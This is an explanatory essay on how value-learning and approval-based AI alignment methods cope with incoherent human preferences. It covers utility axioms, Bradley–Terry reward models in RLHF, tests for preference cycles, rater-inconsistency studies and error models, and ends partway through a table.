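# Approval methods and value learning when human preferences are not coherent

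## What a utility function assumes, and two ways to learn what a person wants

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people they serve would want. In the simplest case, one system serves one person. An assistant might book a woman's travel, move her savings and answer her mail, choosing among several options each time. If she had a single consistent ranking of everything that could happen, the assistant's task would be hard but well defined. It would learn the ranking and bring about the highest-ranked outcome it could. But people often lack such a ranking. She might take a cheap flight over a comfortable one on Monday, pay extra for comfort on Thursday, and say she cannot compare a job offer in another city with staying where she is. The assistant must still act for her, but it is no longer clear what acting well would mean.

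Researchers have proposed two broad approaches. Value learning infers what a person wants from her behaviour or statements, then looks for actions that achieve it. Approval methods choose the action or general policy that she would endorse. The two differ in how consistent her preferences need to be, which is hard to judge without knowing exactly what a consistent ranking requires.

### Four conditions

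A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the outcome with the higher number. Her preferences only have to fit the numbers; she doesn't need to have them in mind. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences fit such a function. They considered lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. A person ranks lotteries by expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability) exactly when her preferences meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out these conditions and the usual doubts about them.

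Completeness requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, yet not consider them equal. The researchers cite experimental work from 2019 and 2023 that found such gaps in real people, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation of what a person prefers. Some economists avoid the problem by defining preference as whatever a person chooses, since everyone has to choose something. This works poorly for an AI system, because a system that learns only from choices will infer a preference for every pair of options, with no record of which choices reflected a judgement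 and which the person made only because they had to choose.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. A car buyer violates this if she prefers the second car to the first because it is faster, the third to the second because it is safer, and the first to the third because it is prettier. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks there may be nothing wrong with her preferences, because a different feature matters in each comparison. The philosopher John Broome replies that a fully described option cannot become better or worse merely because of what it is compared with. If the comparison changes how she sees the car, the description of the option should include that change.

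Continuity requires that, for any three options she ranks as best, middle and worst, there is some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, for $10 violates this condition. Yet most people who say they would refuse any such risk would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny risk of being killed by a car.

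Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with a chance of some third outcome is at least as good as A mixed with the same chance of the same outcome. Many people break it in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais devised. Offered $2400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2500, a 66% chance of $2400 and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain money. Offered a 33% chance of $2500 or a 34% chance of $2400, they go for the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Set the utility of nothing at zero, and the first choice requires

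u(2400) > 0.33 × u(2500) + 0.66 × u(2400), that is, 0.34 × u(2400) > 0.33 × u(2500),

while the second requires 0.33 × u(2500) > 0.34 × u(2400). The people who choose this way can explain themselves perfectly well: walking away with nothing is worse when one could have had $2400 for sure.

Violating a condition is not always a mistake, then. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require completeness. The more common requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions. If she could, many utility functions fit the preferences she already has, and the learner's difficulty is choosing among them, whereas no utility function fits preferences that run in a circle.

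### From a ranking to a scale

For a finite set of options, complete and transitive preferences are enough to produce a ranking, and any numbers in the right order will represent it. A ranking would be enough for an assistant that only chose between outcomes that were sure to happen. But travelers miss connections and investments lose value, so an assistant has to weigh how likely each outcome is against how good or bad it would be, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

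The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coin tosses, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first toss looks better because it averages 3, while the second averages 2.5. But if the numbers express only an order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, because the best outcome is still the best. The second toss then averages 5 and looks better, even though nothing about the person has changed.

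Expected values therefore need a cardinal scale, one on which the distances between outcomes are meaningful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived these distances from gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it has a utility of 4. The two scales express the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but her answers determine everything else. Continuity guarantees that such a point of indifference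 exists, and independence guarantees that the resulting number still holds when Bangkok is a prize in some other gamble.

### Rewards, policies and inference from behaviour

Machine learning has its own version of these ideas. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system may be in. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the value of a course of events is usually the sum of its rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

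A reward function can represent fewer preferences than a utility function. Because it scores one step at a time, it cannot represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the current situation includes the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt that rewards can represent human preferences in general.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of learning a reward function from an agent's behaviour, as Lambert defines it in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback. The system observes what a person does and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good or nearly good way to act. It can then pursue the same reward itself, perhaps by means the person never tried. The method assumes that such a function exists, and it also assumes some account of how the person's behaviour relates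 to it.

### Learning about outcomes and learning about actions

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard example of value learning, learns how good different results are for a person. Approval methods learn how the person would judge the AI's own actions. Suppose an airline cancels her flight. A value learner predicts what each replacement flight would lead to and books the one with the highest expected value, based on its estimate of how much she cares about price, arrival time and sleep. An approval-based assistant predicts how she would judge it for booking the 6 a.m. flight, and books that flight if she wouldn't judge any other action more favorably.

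The two may well book the same seat, but they differ in whose forecast they use. The value learner combines her values with its own beliefs about delays and connections, while the approval method relies on her judgement of an action, which already mixes her values with her beliefs. Approval methods include Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking it over, and Abram Demski's policy alignment, in which the AI takes the action that looks best given the person's beliefs and values.

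Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that this shift removes some of the burden. Judging how good an entire future would be, on reflection, may require more knowledge than humanity has. To judge an action, a person needs to know only what the AI knows. If one of two boxes holds a diamond, she only has to tell which is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence. The designers also do not have to assume that a real-valued utility function represents her values. Her ratings still have to put the available actions in some order, because the agent takes the one with the top rating, but they do not have to agree with the ratings she gave last week to a different set of actions.

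Approval methods are limited by what the person can understand. An AI working on new nanotechnology may consider a plan that uses concepts its overseer has never encountered. The 2026 essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* points out that her present judgement is then of little use in evaluating the plan.

Value learning can be ambitious or narrow, and the narrow kind is close to approval methods. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, describes an ambitious learner that acquires a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes so fully that it could go on pursuing her goals after her death. Over months and years, it might do things she would never have thought of. A narrow learner finds out what she is trying to do now. It learns that she wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants one software bug fixed without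 causing another, and it corrects only errors that she would recognise as errors.

Incoherent preferences are a bigger problem for ambitious value learning than for narrow value learning, because the ambitious approach has to answer the questions on which people contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many such cases. A narrow learner can leave these questions unanswered. Where a person's preferences conflict or don't cover a case, it only needs to do as well as she would have, plus make the improvements she would reliably count as improvements.

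One objection to stopping there is that a capable machine will eventually make far better plans than any human, and a learner that only tidies up human plans would waste that ability. Christiano answers that some of a person's narrow goals are far-reaching. She wants to stay in control of her AI systems, gain resources, and better understand what she wants, and a machine could use its full ability to serve those goals while the large questions stay open. That seems a fair reply so long as she can state such goals without contradiction, though "staying in control" is vaguer, as a goal to learn, than a preference for Tuesday.

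In another Arbital essay, Christiano groups narrow value learners with approval-directed agents and systems that imitate their users, because all of them work from the user's short-term preferences. He acknowledges that the group has no sharp boundary. A chess player can have preferences about her next move, keeping her bishop, winning the game, the respect that winning would bring, and living a fulfilling life. "Action" and "outcome" are the ends of that series, and a method can work from preferences at any point along it.

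### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made preference learning common in practice, belongs to both families. People judge which of two outputs from a language model is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that score well.

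To get from comparisons to scores, they need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × u), where u is its utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to choosing the best option every time. With two options i and j and β set to 1, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula:

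P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(u_j − u_i))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points give 88%, and three points give 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

The formula allows only for random inconsistency. Suppose a person compares three drafts of a letter many times, each pair equally often, and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. The first two frequencies put A one point above B and B one point above C, so the formula predicts that she will choose A over C 88% of the time, but she chooses C 73% of the time. The best fit to all three frequencies gives the drafts equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong each time. The formula also gives two drafts equal scores whether a person is indifferent between them or cannot compare them and picks each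 half the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula bases the distances on this scale on how regularly a person picks the better outcome, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, used in the holiday example, bases them on how much risk she would take to get it. The two measures can disagree. If the leaflets are confusing, she may pick the better of two pension plans only 55% of the time, and the formula will put the plans 0.2 points apart even if the better one is worth thousands to her.

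The approval half of this method is that people judge the AI's own output. In a pure approval method, each judgement could stand alone as an opinion about this output in this situation. Here, though, the reward model puts all the judgements on one scale, and training then pushes the language model to score higher on it, as if the scale were the person's utility function. Lambert observes that such a model at best compresses preferences with many dimensions into one number. In his account, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies this under assumptions that fit the practice poorly, because people's preferences shift while they label a long series of examples, and the way a screen displays the choices affects what they pick. Developers also usually pool many people's comparisons, although the theorem supplies no common unit for different people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find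 the same assumption of a utility function in direct preference optimization, which drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

A more recent training method combines the families differently. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner agreed with a description of it in which the AI receives two rewards at each step, one for how well it did at the task and one for how much sense the action makes to humans in the long term. In the middle of a plan, the task reward is often zero, so human approval mostly guides the AI. Training maximises the sum of the two rewards, which assumes that results and approval can be traded off at some rate.

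Someone has to set that rate, and the person's approval of single actions doesn't supply it. Which of these assumptions can value learning and approval methods each do without: comparability, transitivity, a scale that works for gambles, or a formula that links choices to wants?

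## Testing whether a person's preferences are coherent

How well a method works depends partly on the person, because a method that copes with one kind of incoherence may fail on another. Mara is an invented woman whose assistant records her choices. When she has a free hour, she can go to an exercise class, catch up on work or watch a film, and the assistant has offered her each pair of these options 100 times. She chose the class over work 70 times, work over the film 70 times, and the film over the class 70 times. She also has two job offers that she cannot rank, even when £1,000 is added to either salary. She wants to attend the class but does not want to be made to.

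No single utility function fits this record as it stands. The three difficulties have little in common, so each needs its own test. Two further kinds of incoherence also need their own tests, but the assistant has no data on them yet.

| Kind of incoherence | Test | Sign of it | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Offer every pair of options many times | Majority choices run in a circle | Class over work, work over film, film over class, 70 times in 100 each |
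| Incomparability | Improve one option slightly, then the other | Neither improvement settles the choice | £1,000 more on either job settles nothing |
| Dependence on wording or on the options offered | Reword the question, or add another option | The choice changes although the facts have not | No data |
| Reversal over time | Repeat the question after a delay | The answer changes without new information | No data |
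| Conflict with a meta-preference | Keep the outcome fixed and vary how it comes about | She welcomes the outcome by one route and rejects it by another | Wants to attend, does not want to be made to |

### Ties, wording, delay and compulsion

Call the jobs A and B, and let A+ be job A with £1,000 more. Mara prefers A+ to A. If she were exactly indifferent between A and B, they would have the same utility, so A+ would have a higher utility than B and she would choose it. She doesn't, so no utilities fit her preferences. Testing the raise on B as well guards against the possibility that she slightly preferred B and the £1,000 on A only cancelled that preference.

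The assistant should confirm that she prefers A+ to A, since the extra money might be too little for her to care about. It should also ask whether she has read both contracts, because she may have a preference she hasn't discovered yet for lack of information. It can then ask about larger raises to find out how much more money it would take for her to form a preference, perhaps £10,000.

The test only works if the person can decline to choose. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober criticise the usual laboratory method for not allowing this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A button marked "about the same" helps, but people may press it either because they are indifferent or because they cannot compare the options.

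To test for dependence on wording, the assistant describes the same facts in two ways. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options or rate them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B directly but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Someone might choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, then put a higher price on the large one. A system that learned from this person's choices would draw the opposite conclusion from one that learned from their prices. A preference between two options can also depend on what else is on offer. For example, adding a third, clearly worse film might make Mara switch from the class to the original film.

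Testing for reversals over time requires asking a person the same question at least three times, because two different answers could mean that she has changed her mind. If her answer changes once and then stays the same, that suggests a real change. If it goes back and forth though she has learned nothing new, that suggests she had no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for this. She may have no opinion and answer only to be cooperative, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Or she may form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, in which case her answer still carries some information about what she cares about. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their earlier answers.

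A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or about how others act on them. Suppose Mara would most like to go to the class because she decided to, would next prefer to stay at home, and would least like to go because the assistant had cancelled her film ticket. Her ranking is coherent, but a system that recorded only whether she attends would record attendance as both better and worse than staying at home. The conflict goes away if the description of each outcome includes how it came about, much as Broome recommended for the car buyer. A conflict is harder to remove if she wants to watch the film and also wishes she didn't want to, because it is about her wants, and a fuller description of the evening won't resolve it.

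### False cycles

Cycles are harder to interpret, because a large majority cycle can arise when nobody's preferences run in a circle. Suppose three colleagues each have a coherent ranking:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Class | Work | Film |
| Ben | Work | Film | Class |
| Chloe | Film | Class | Work |

Ana and Chloe prefer the class to work, Ana and Ben prefer work to the film, and Ben and Chloe prefer the film to the class. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. It matters to developers who pool many people's comparisons to train one reward model, because a cycle in the pooled comparisons doesn't show that any one person's preferences are cyclic.

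Pooling one language model's answers to repeated questions can also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces such cycles to a mixture of competing orderings. This is a reason to be cautious about cycle rates such as those in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where AI judges of long answers violated transitivity in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases, depending on the model.

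One person's choices can also produce a false cycle if her circumstances vary. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a doctoral student who meets his adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and offers her two meeting places each time. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. The student doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the meeting place nearest to it, so her ranking is coherent on any given day.

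Mixtures of coherent rankings can only go so far, and this provides a test. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "class over work", "work over film" and "film over class", because all three together make a circle. However often a person switches between rankings, then, the three underlying percentages cannot add up to more than 200. Regenwetter and colleagues express the same limit as a triangle inequality:

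P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The test can detect incoherent preferences even when a person's choices look orderly. Another adviser in the example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the maximum of 1.

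Mara's percentages add up to 210, which gives 1.1 in the inequality. But with 100 choices per pair, the standard error of her total is about 8 points, so her total is only 1.3 standard errors over the limit. Chance would produce an excess that large roughly one time in ten, even if every choice came from a coherent ranking.

As with the three drafts of a letter, one fixed ranking with random slips cannot explain her cycle, since each of her counts is four standard errors from an even split. But she may have several rankings, putting the class first when she is rested, work first before a deadline, and the film first when she is tired. Ruling this out from her choices alone would take about 1,000 choices per pair, which at the same rates would put her total four standard errors over the limit. It would be easier to record her circumstances each time. If they explain the cycle, the choices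 she makes in any one circumstance, such as when she is tired, will fit a single ranking.

### Intransitive choice in the laboratory

The best-known evidence of real preference cycles comes from an experiment designed to produce them, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). The psychologist Amos Tversky used a series of five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He printed the prizes as figures but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability would be hard to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighboring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning. Anyone who does this must have preferences that form a cycle somewhere in the series.

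Tversky tried the gambles on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six of the eight had majority cycles, five of them statistically significant by his test. One student chose each gamble over its safer neighbor between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the riskiest gamble over the safest only 15% of the time. Another explained that he took the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart.

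Regenwetter and colleagues doubt that these results show intransitive preferences. Tversky counted someone as preferring x to y if she chose x over y more than half the time, and someone whose ranking varies but is always coherent can fail that test, as the adviser did. He also used the wrong distribution in his statistical analysis. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data with the correct one and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead of Tversky's criterion, and only one of the eight students violated it significantly.

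They then ran the experiment on 18 students at the University of Illinois without screening anyone. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One student significantly violated the inequality in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the set with prizes such as movie rentals and coffee. Counting cycles would have been misleading, because twelve of the 52 sets of choices that passed contained more cycles than one of the two that failed. The researchers also reanalyzed 107 sets of choices pooled across people from earlier studies and found four significant violations, about what chance would produce.

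Passing the test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive. In simulations with random alternatives to the mixture model, the test rejected the model 77% of the time, so it would miss some real violations. It also assumes that repeated choices are independent, and other psychologists have since reported evidence that they are not. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture that included intransitive preferences might fit the same data. But attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern have mostly failed. *Risky decision making*, a later paper on transitivity, lists several of them, including the study in Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. An assistant that finds a cycle should therefore check whether circumstances changed before concluding that the person's preferences are circular.

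### Judgements of AI outputs

Unstable answers are much easier to find than genuine cycles, and they appear in the kind of judgements developers use to train AI systems. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was low when someone had first called a response only slightly better, so the researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test their models.

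Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two existing collections of human ratings. In PRISM, where people score AI responses out of 100, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, and 44 of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. One person gave a plain greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. Because they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

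In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the 281 comparisons differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. These errors did not cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but the researchers have not established whether doing so would improve reward models.

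The wording of the instructions has a smaller effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

People may not notice when a record of their preferences is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant praised an answer as "specific and accurate" a moment after rejecting it. This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page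 displayed only one response, and someone might forget which of two unfamiliar texts she picked and still pick the same one again. The result is stronger evidence against trusting people's explanations. If the assistant asks Mara why she chose the film, she may give a sincere reason even if the record is wrong and she chose the class.

Some judgements are more stable. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay. Their scores moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The measures are too different to compare this directly with the 68% agreement on preferences, but people may well judge how similar two texts are more consistently than they judge which one they prefer.

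### Is incoherence a mistake?

Suppose Mara's preferences still form a cycle after all these checks. Whether the assistant should correct them depends on whether she is making a mistake. The usual argument that she is making one is that cyclic preferences expose her to sure losses. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and any fruit to none. She starts with an apple and pays a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more to swap the pear for an apple. She ends up with an apple again and less money, which she could have spent on fruit. On this view, anyone who avoids all such losses must be maximizing expected utility.

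A person can incur this loss without being swindled. Tversky describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2089. He adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, each time thinking the extra cost is negligible, until the price reaches $2593. At that point he would rather have the simple car.

One reply is that the theory doesn't restrict what people may want. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not lost anything if she wanted a trip. By the same reasoning, the buyer of three fruits may have wanted that exact sequence of trades, and any behavior is coherent under some utility function over whole histories. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that we can't predict from the theorems how advanced AI systems will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that someone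 isn't coherent just because an observer can describe them that way. She imagines an assistant that buys a $5 gym membership, upgrades for $2 to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. If it was trying to get a good membership and save money, it did badly by its own standards, even though one could say that it wanted this sequence. Whether Mara's choices are coherent likewise depends on what she wants from her free hour, which we can't determine from the list of her choices.

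Another reply is that the losses rarely happen. Tversky points out that people usually decide in sequence. Someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y is committed to z, and x may no longer be available. A rule that ignores small differences also saves effort and usually gives good results, unless someone designs the options to exploit it, as Tversky did in his experiment. AI Impacts adds that the threat of loss will change someone's preferences only if she can detect the problem, thinks the likely loss is large enough to bother with, wants to avoid it, and can change her preferences. These are good reasons for a person not to worry much about a cycle, but they are weaker when an assistant trades on her behalf, because it may receive far more offers than she would.

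Incomparability is easier to defend than circular preferences. Suppose Mara holds the better-paid offer, A+. She might swap it for B, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A, since she doesn't prefer B to A. She would have given up £1,000 for nothing. But she doesn't prefer either swap to keeping the job she holds, whereas someone with circular preferences wants to make each swap. Mara can avoid the loss without ranking A against B, by refusing any job that is worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise deny that rationality requires coherence across all of an agent's preferences, and suggest building AI systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. The sure-loss argument therefore gives the assistant a reason to question a real cycle, but little reason to make Mara rank the jobs.

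People have mixed opinions of their own cycles. In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants. Most participants in the main session produced more cycles than transitive preferences with random error would explain, and none of them had noticed. When one student saw his own choices, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky then explained the rule the student seemed to have followed, which was to ignore small differences in intellectual ability and decide on the other scores. The student called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and thought he had probably used it before. His choices fit both explanations, so a system that learned only from them would have to assume either that he had made a mistake or that he had chosen as he intended.

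## Value learning with one utility function and a model of human error

The most common way to handle choices like Mara's is to assume that she has one utility function and that any choice inconsistent with it is a mistake. The designer picks an error model, which describes how a person with given utilities would behave, including the mistakes they would make. The system finds the utilities that make her recorded choices most probable under that model, then does whatever scores highest by those utilities, without reproducing her mistakes. If Mara keeps leaving her umbrella at home, an assistant that copied her would leave it there too, but one that attributed this to forgetfulness would pack it.

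The error model therefore does most of the work, because it determines which parts of her behaviour the assistant preserves and which it corrects.

### Fitting noisy rationality to Mara's evenings

The simplest error model is noisy rationality. With β set to 1, a 70% preference corresponds to a utility gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Mara's three majorities therefore require

u(class) − u(work) = 0.85
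u(work) − u(film) = 0.85
u(film) − u(class) = 0.85

The left-hand sides add up to zero, because each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right-hand sides add up to 2.54, so no three utilities can satisfy all the equations.

As with the three drafts of a letter, the best fit gives all three options equal utility and so predicts 50% for every pair. This is because the best fit matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, and the class, work and the film each won 100 of their 200 comparisons.

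The usual measure of fit is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice she made. Equal utilities lose 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per choice, while a model that predicted 70% each time would lose 0.611. Over 300 choices, this difference makes her record about 50 billion times more probable under the true frequencies than under equal utilities.

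The equal utilities are also ambiguous. Mara's choices depend only on β multiplied by utility, so a fit of zero could mean that she doesn't care how she spends the evening, or that she cares a great deal but chooses at random. In the first case any booking will do, but in the second some bookings are much better for her than others, and we can't tell which from the record.

Optimising the fitted utility function makes the problem worse. Suppose she had chosen the class over work 72 times instead of 70. The class would then have 102 wins, the film 100 and work 98, and the best fit would put the class about 0.03 points above the film. An assistant that maximised this function would book the class every free evening, even though she chose the film over the class 70 times in 100.

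The job offers need a different error model, perhaps one in which Mara has exact utilities for both jobs but can't perceive differences worth less than £10,000 in salary. The assistant would then have to discover a preference that she can't detect and that her choices don't reveal.

### Models of particular biases

Many human mistakes are systematic, and a model that treats them as noise can get a person's values wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

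The three researchers kept the noisy choice rule and added two sources of error. One is false belief, where the person acts on her own probabilities, which may be wrong. The other is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward that arrives after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k measures her impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because today they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

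How such a person behaves depends on whether she foresees this. In a small simulated town, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and stops to eat there. The same shop had a closer branch, so her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along. Evans and colleagues call her Naive, because she plans as if her later self will weigh her options as she does now. Beth, who has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe.

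Their program considers combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, and calculates the probability of each combination given the observed route. For Alice's route, it finds that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. If a noodle shop near Beth's route has closed, the program also finds that she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

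The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants who knew that the character liked the cafe rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, and gave the highest ratings to those about temptation. In another, 71 participants explained a route without knowing this. The program's three most likely explanations matched theirs, with false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time inconsistency.

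In the most telling test, one character went to the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. A model without discounting infers that the character prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The model with discounting gave a 59% probability that the character prefers the cafe, and 54% of judgements from 50 participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The model and the participants could also agree and both be wrong, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

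Discounting alone can't explain Mara's cycle if she makes every choice at the same point in the evening, because each option then has one discounted value, and those values form a ranking. Discounting could explain the cycle if the timing varied. Suppose the assistant asked her to choose between the class and work, and between work and the film, a day in advance, but asked her to choose between the film and the class just before the film started. Someone who values the class most and the film least might then choose as Mara did, giving in to temptation only in the last choice.

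### Why unlimited data would not settle it

A richer record would include timing, tiredness and much else. Christiano considered the extreme case, in which an AI system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system would still have to work out, to a reasonable approximation, what she wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it wide open.

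Designers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. Here the predictions are already perfect, and a perfect model of a person only lets the assistant imitate her. To do better than she does, the assistant has to know which of her actions to correct, and accurate predictions don't identify them. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of rationally pursuing their goals would be any simpler than fully describing human behaviour. Evolution produced the brain, so the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what Mara wants from an assistant.

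He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people come close to acting rationally. He doesn't expect these models to work for designing a city or running a company.

One could try to avoid modelling every mistake by giving people more information and more time to think, and having the system learn how their judgements change. This replaces the error model with the assumption that deliberation improves a person's judgements and that those judgements eventually settle. But Mara's choices might keep changing no matter how long she thought about them.

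### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. They assume that the learner knows π perfectly, to give it every advantage.

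Any reward function is compatible with the person's policy π given the right planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, and watching the person in more environments doesn't help.

Three of the compatible pairs are degenerate: they fit the behaviour perfectly but explain none of it. Another pair reverses whatever explanation seems reasonable. Suppose the reasonable explanation of Mara's evenings is that she values the class most but sometimes fails to go because she is tired. The pair in each row below fits her behaviour equally well.

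| Pair | How she plans | What she wants | What an assistant serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
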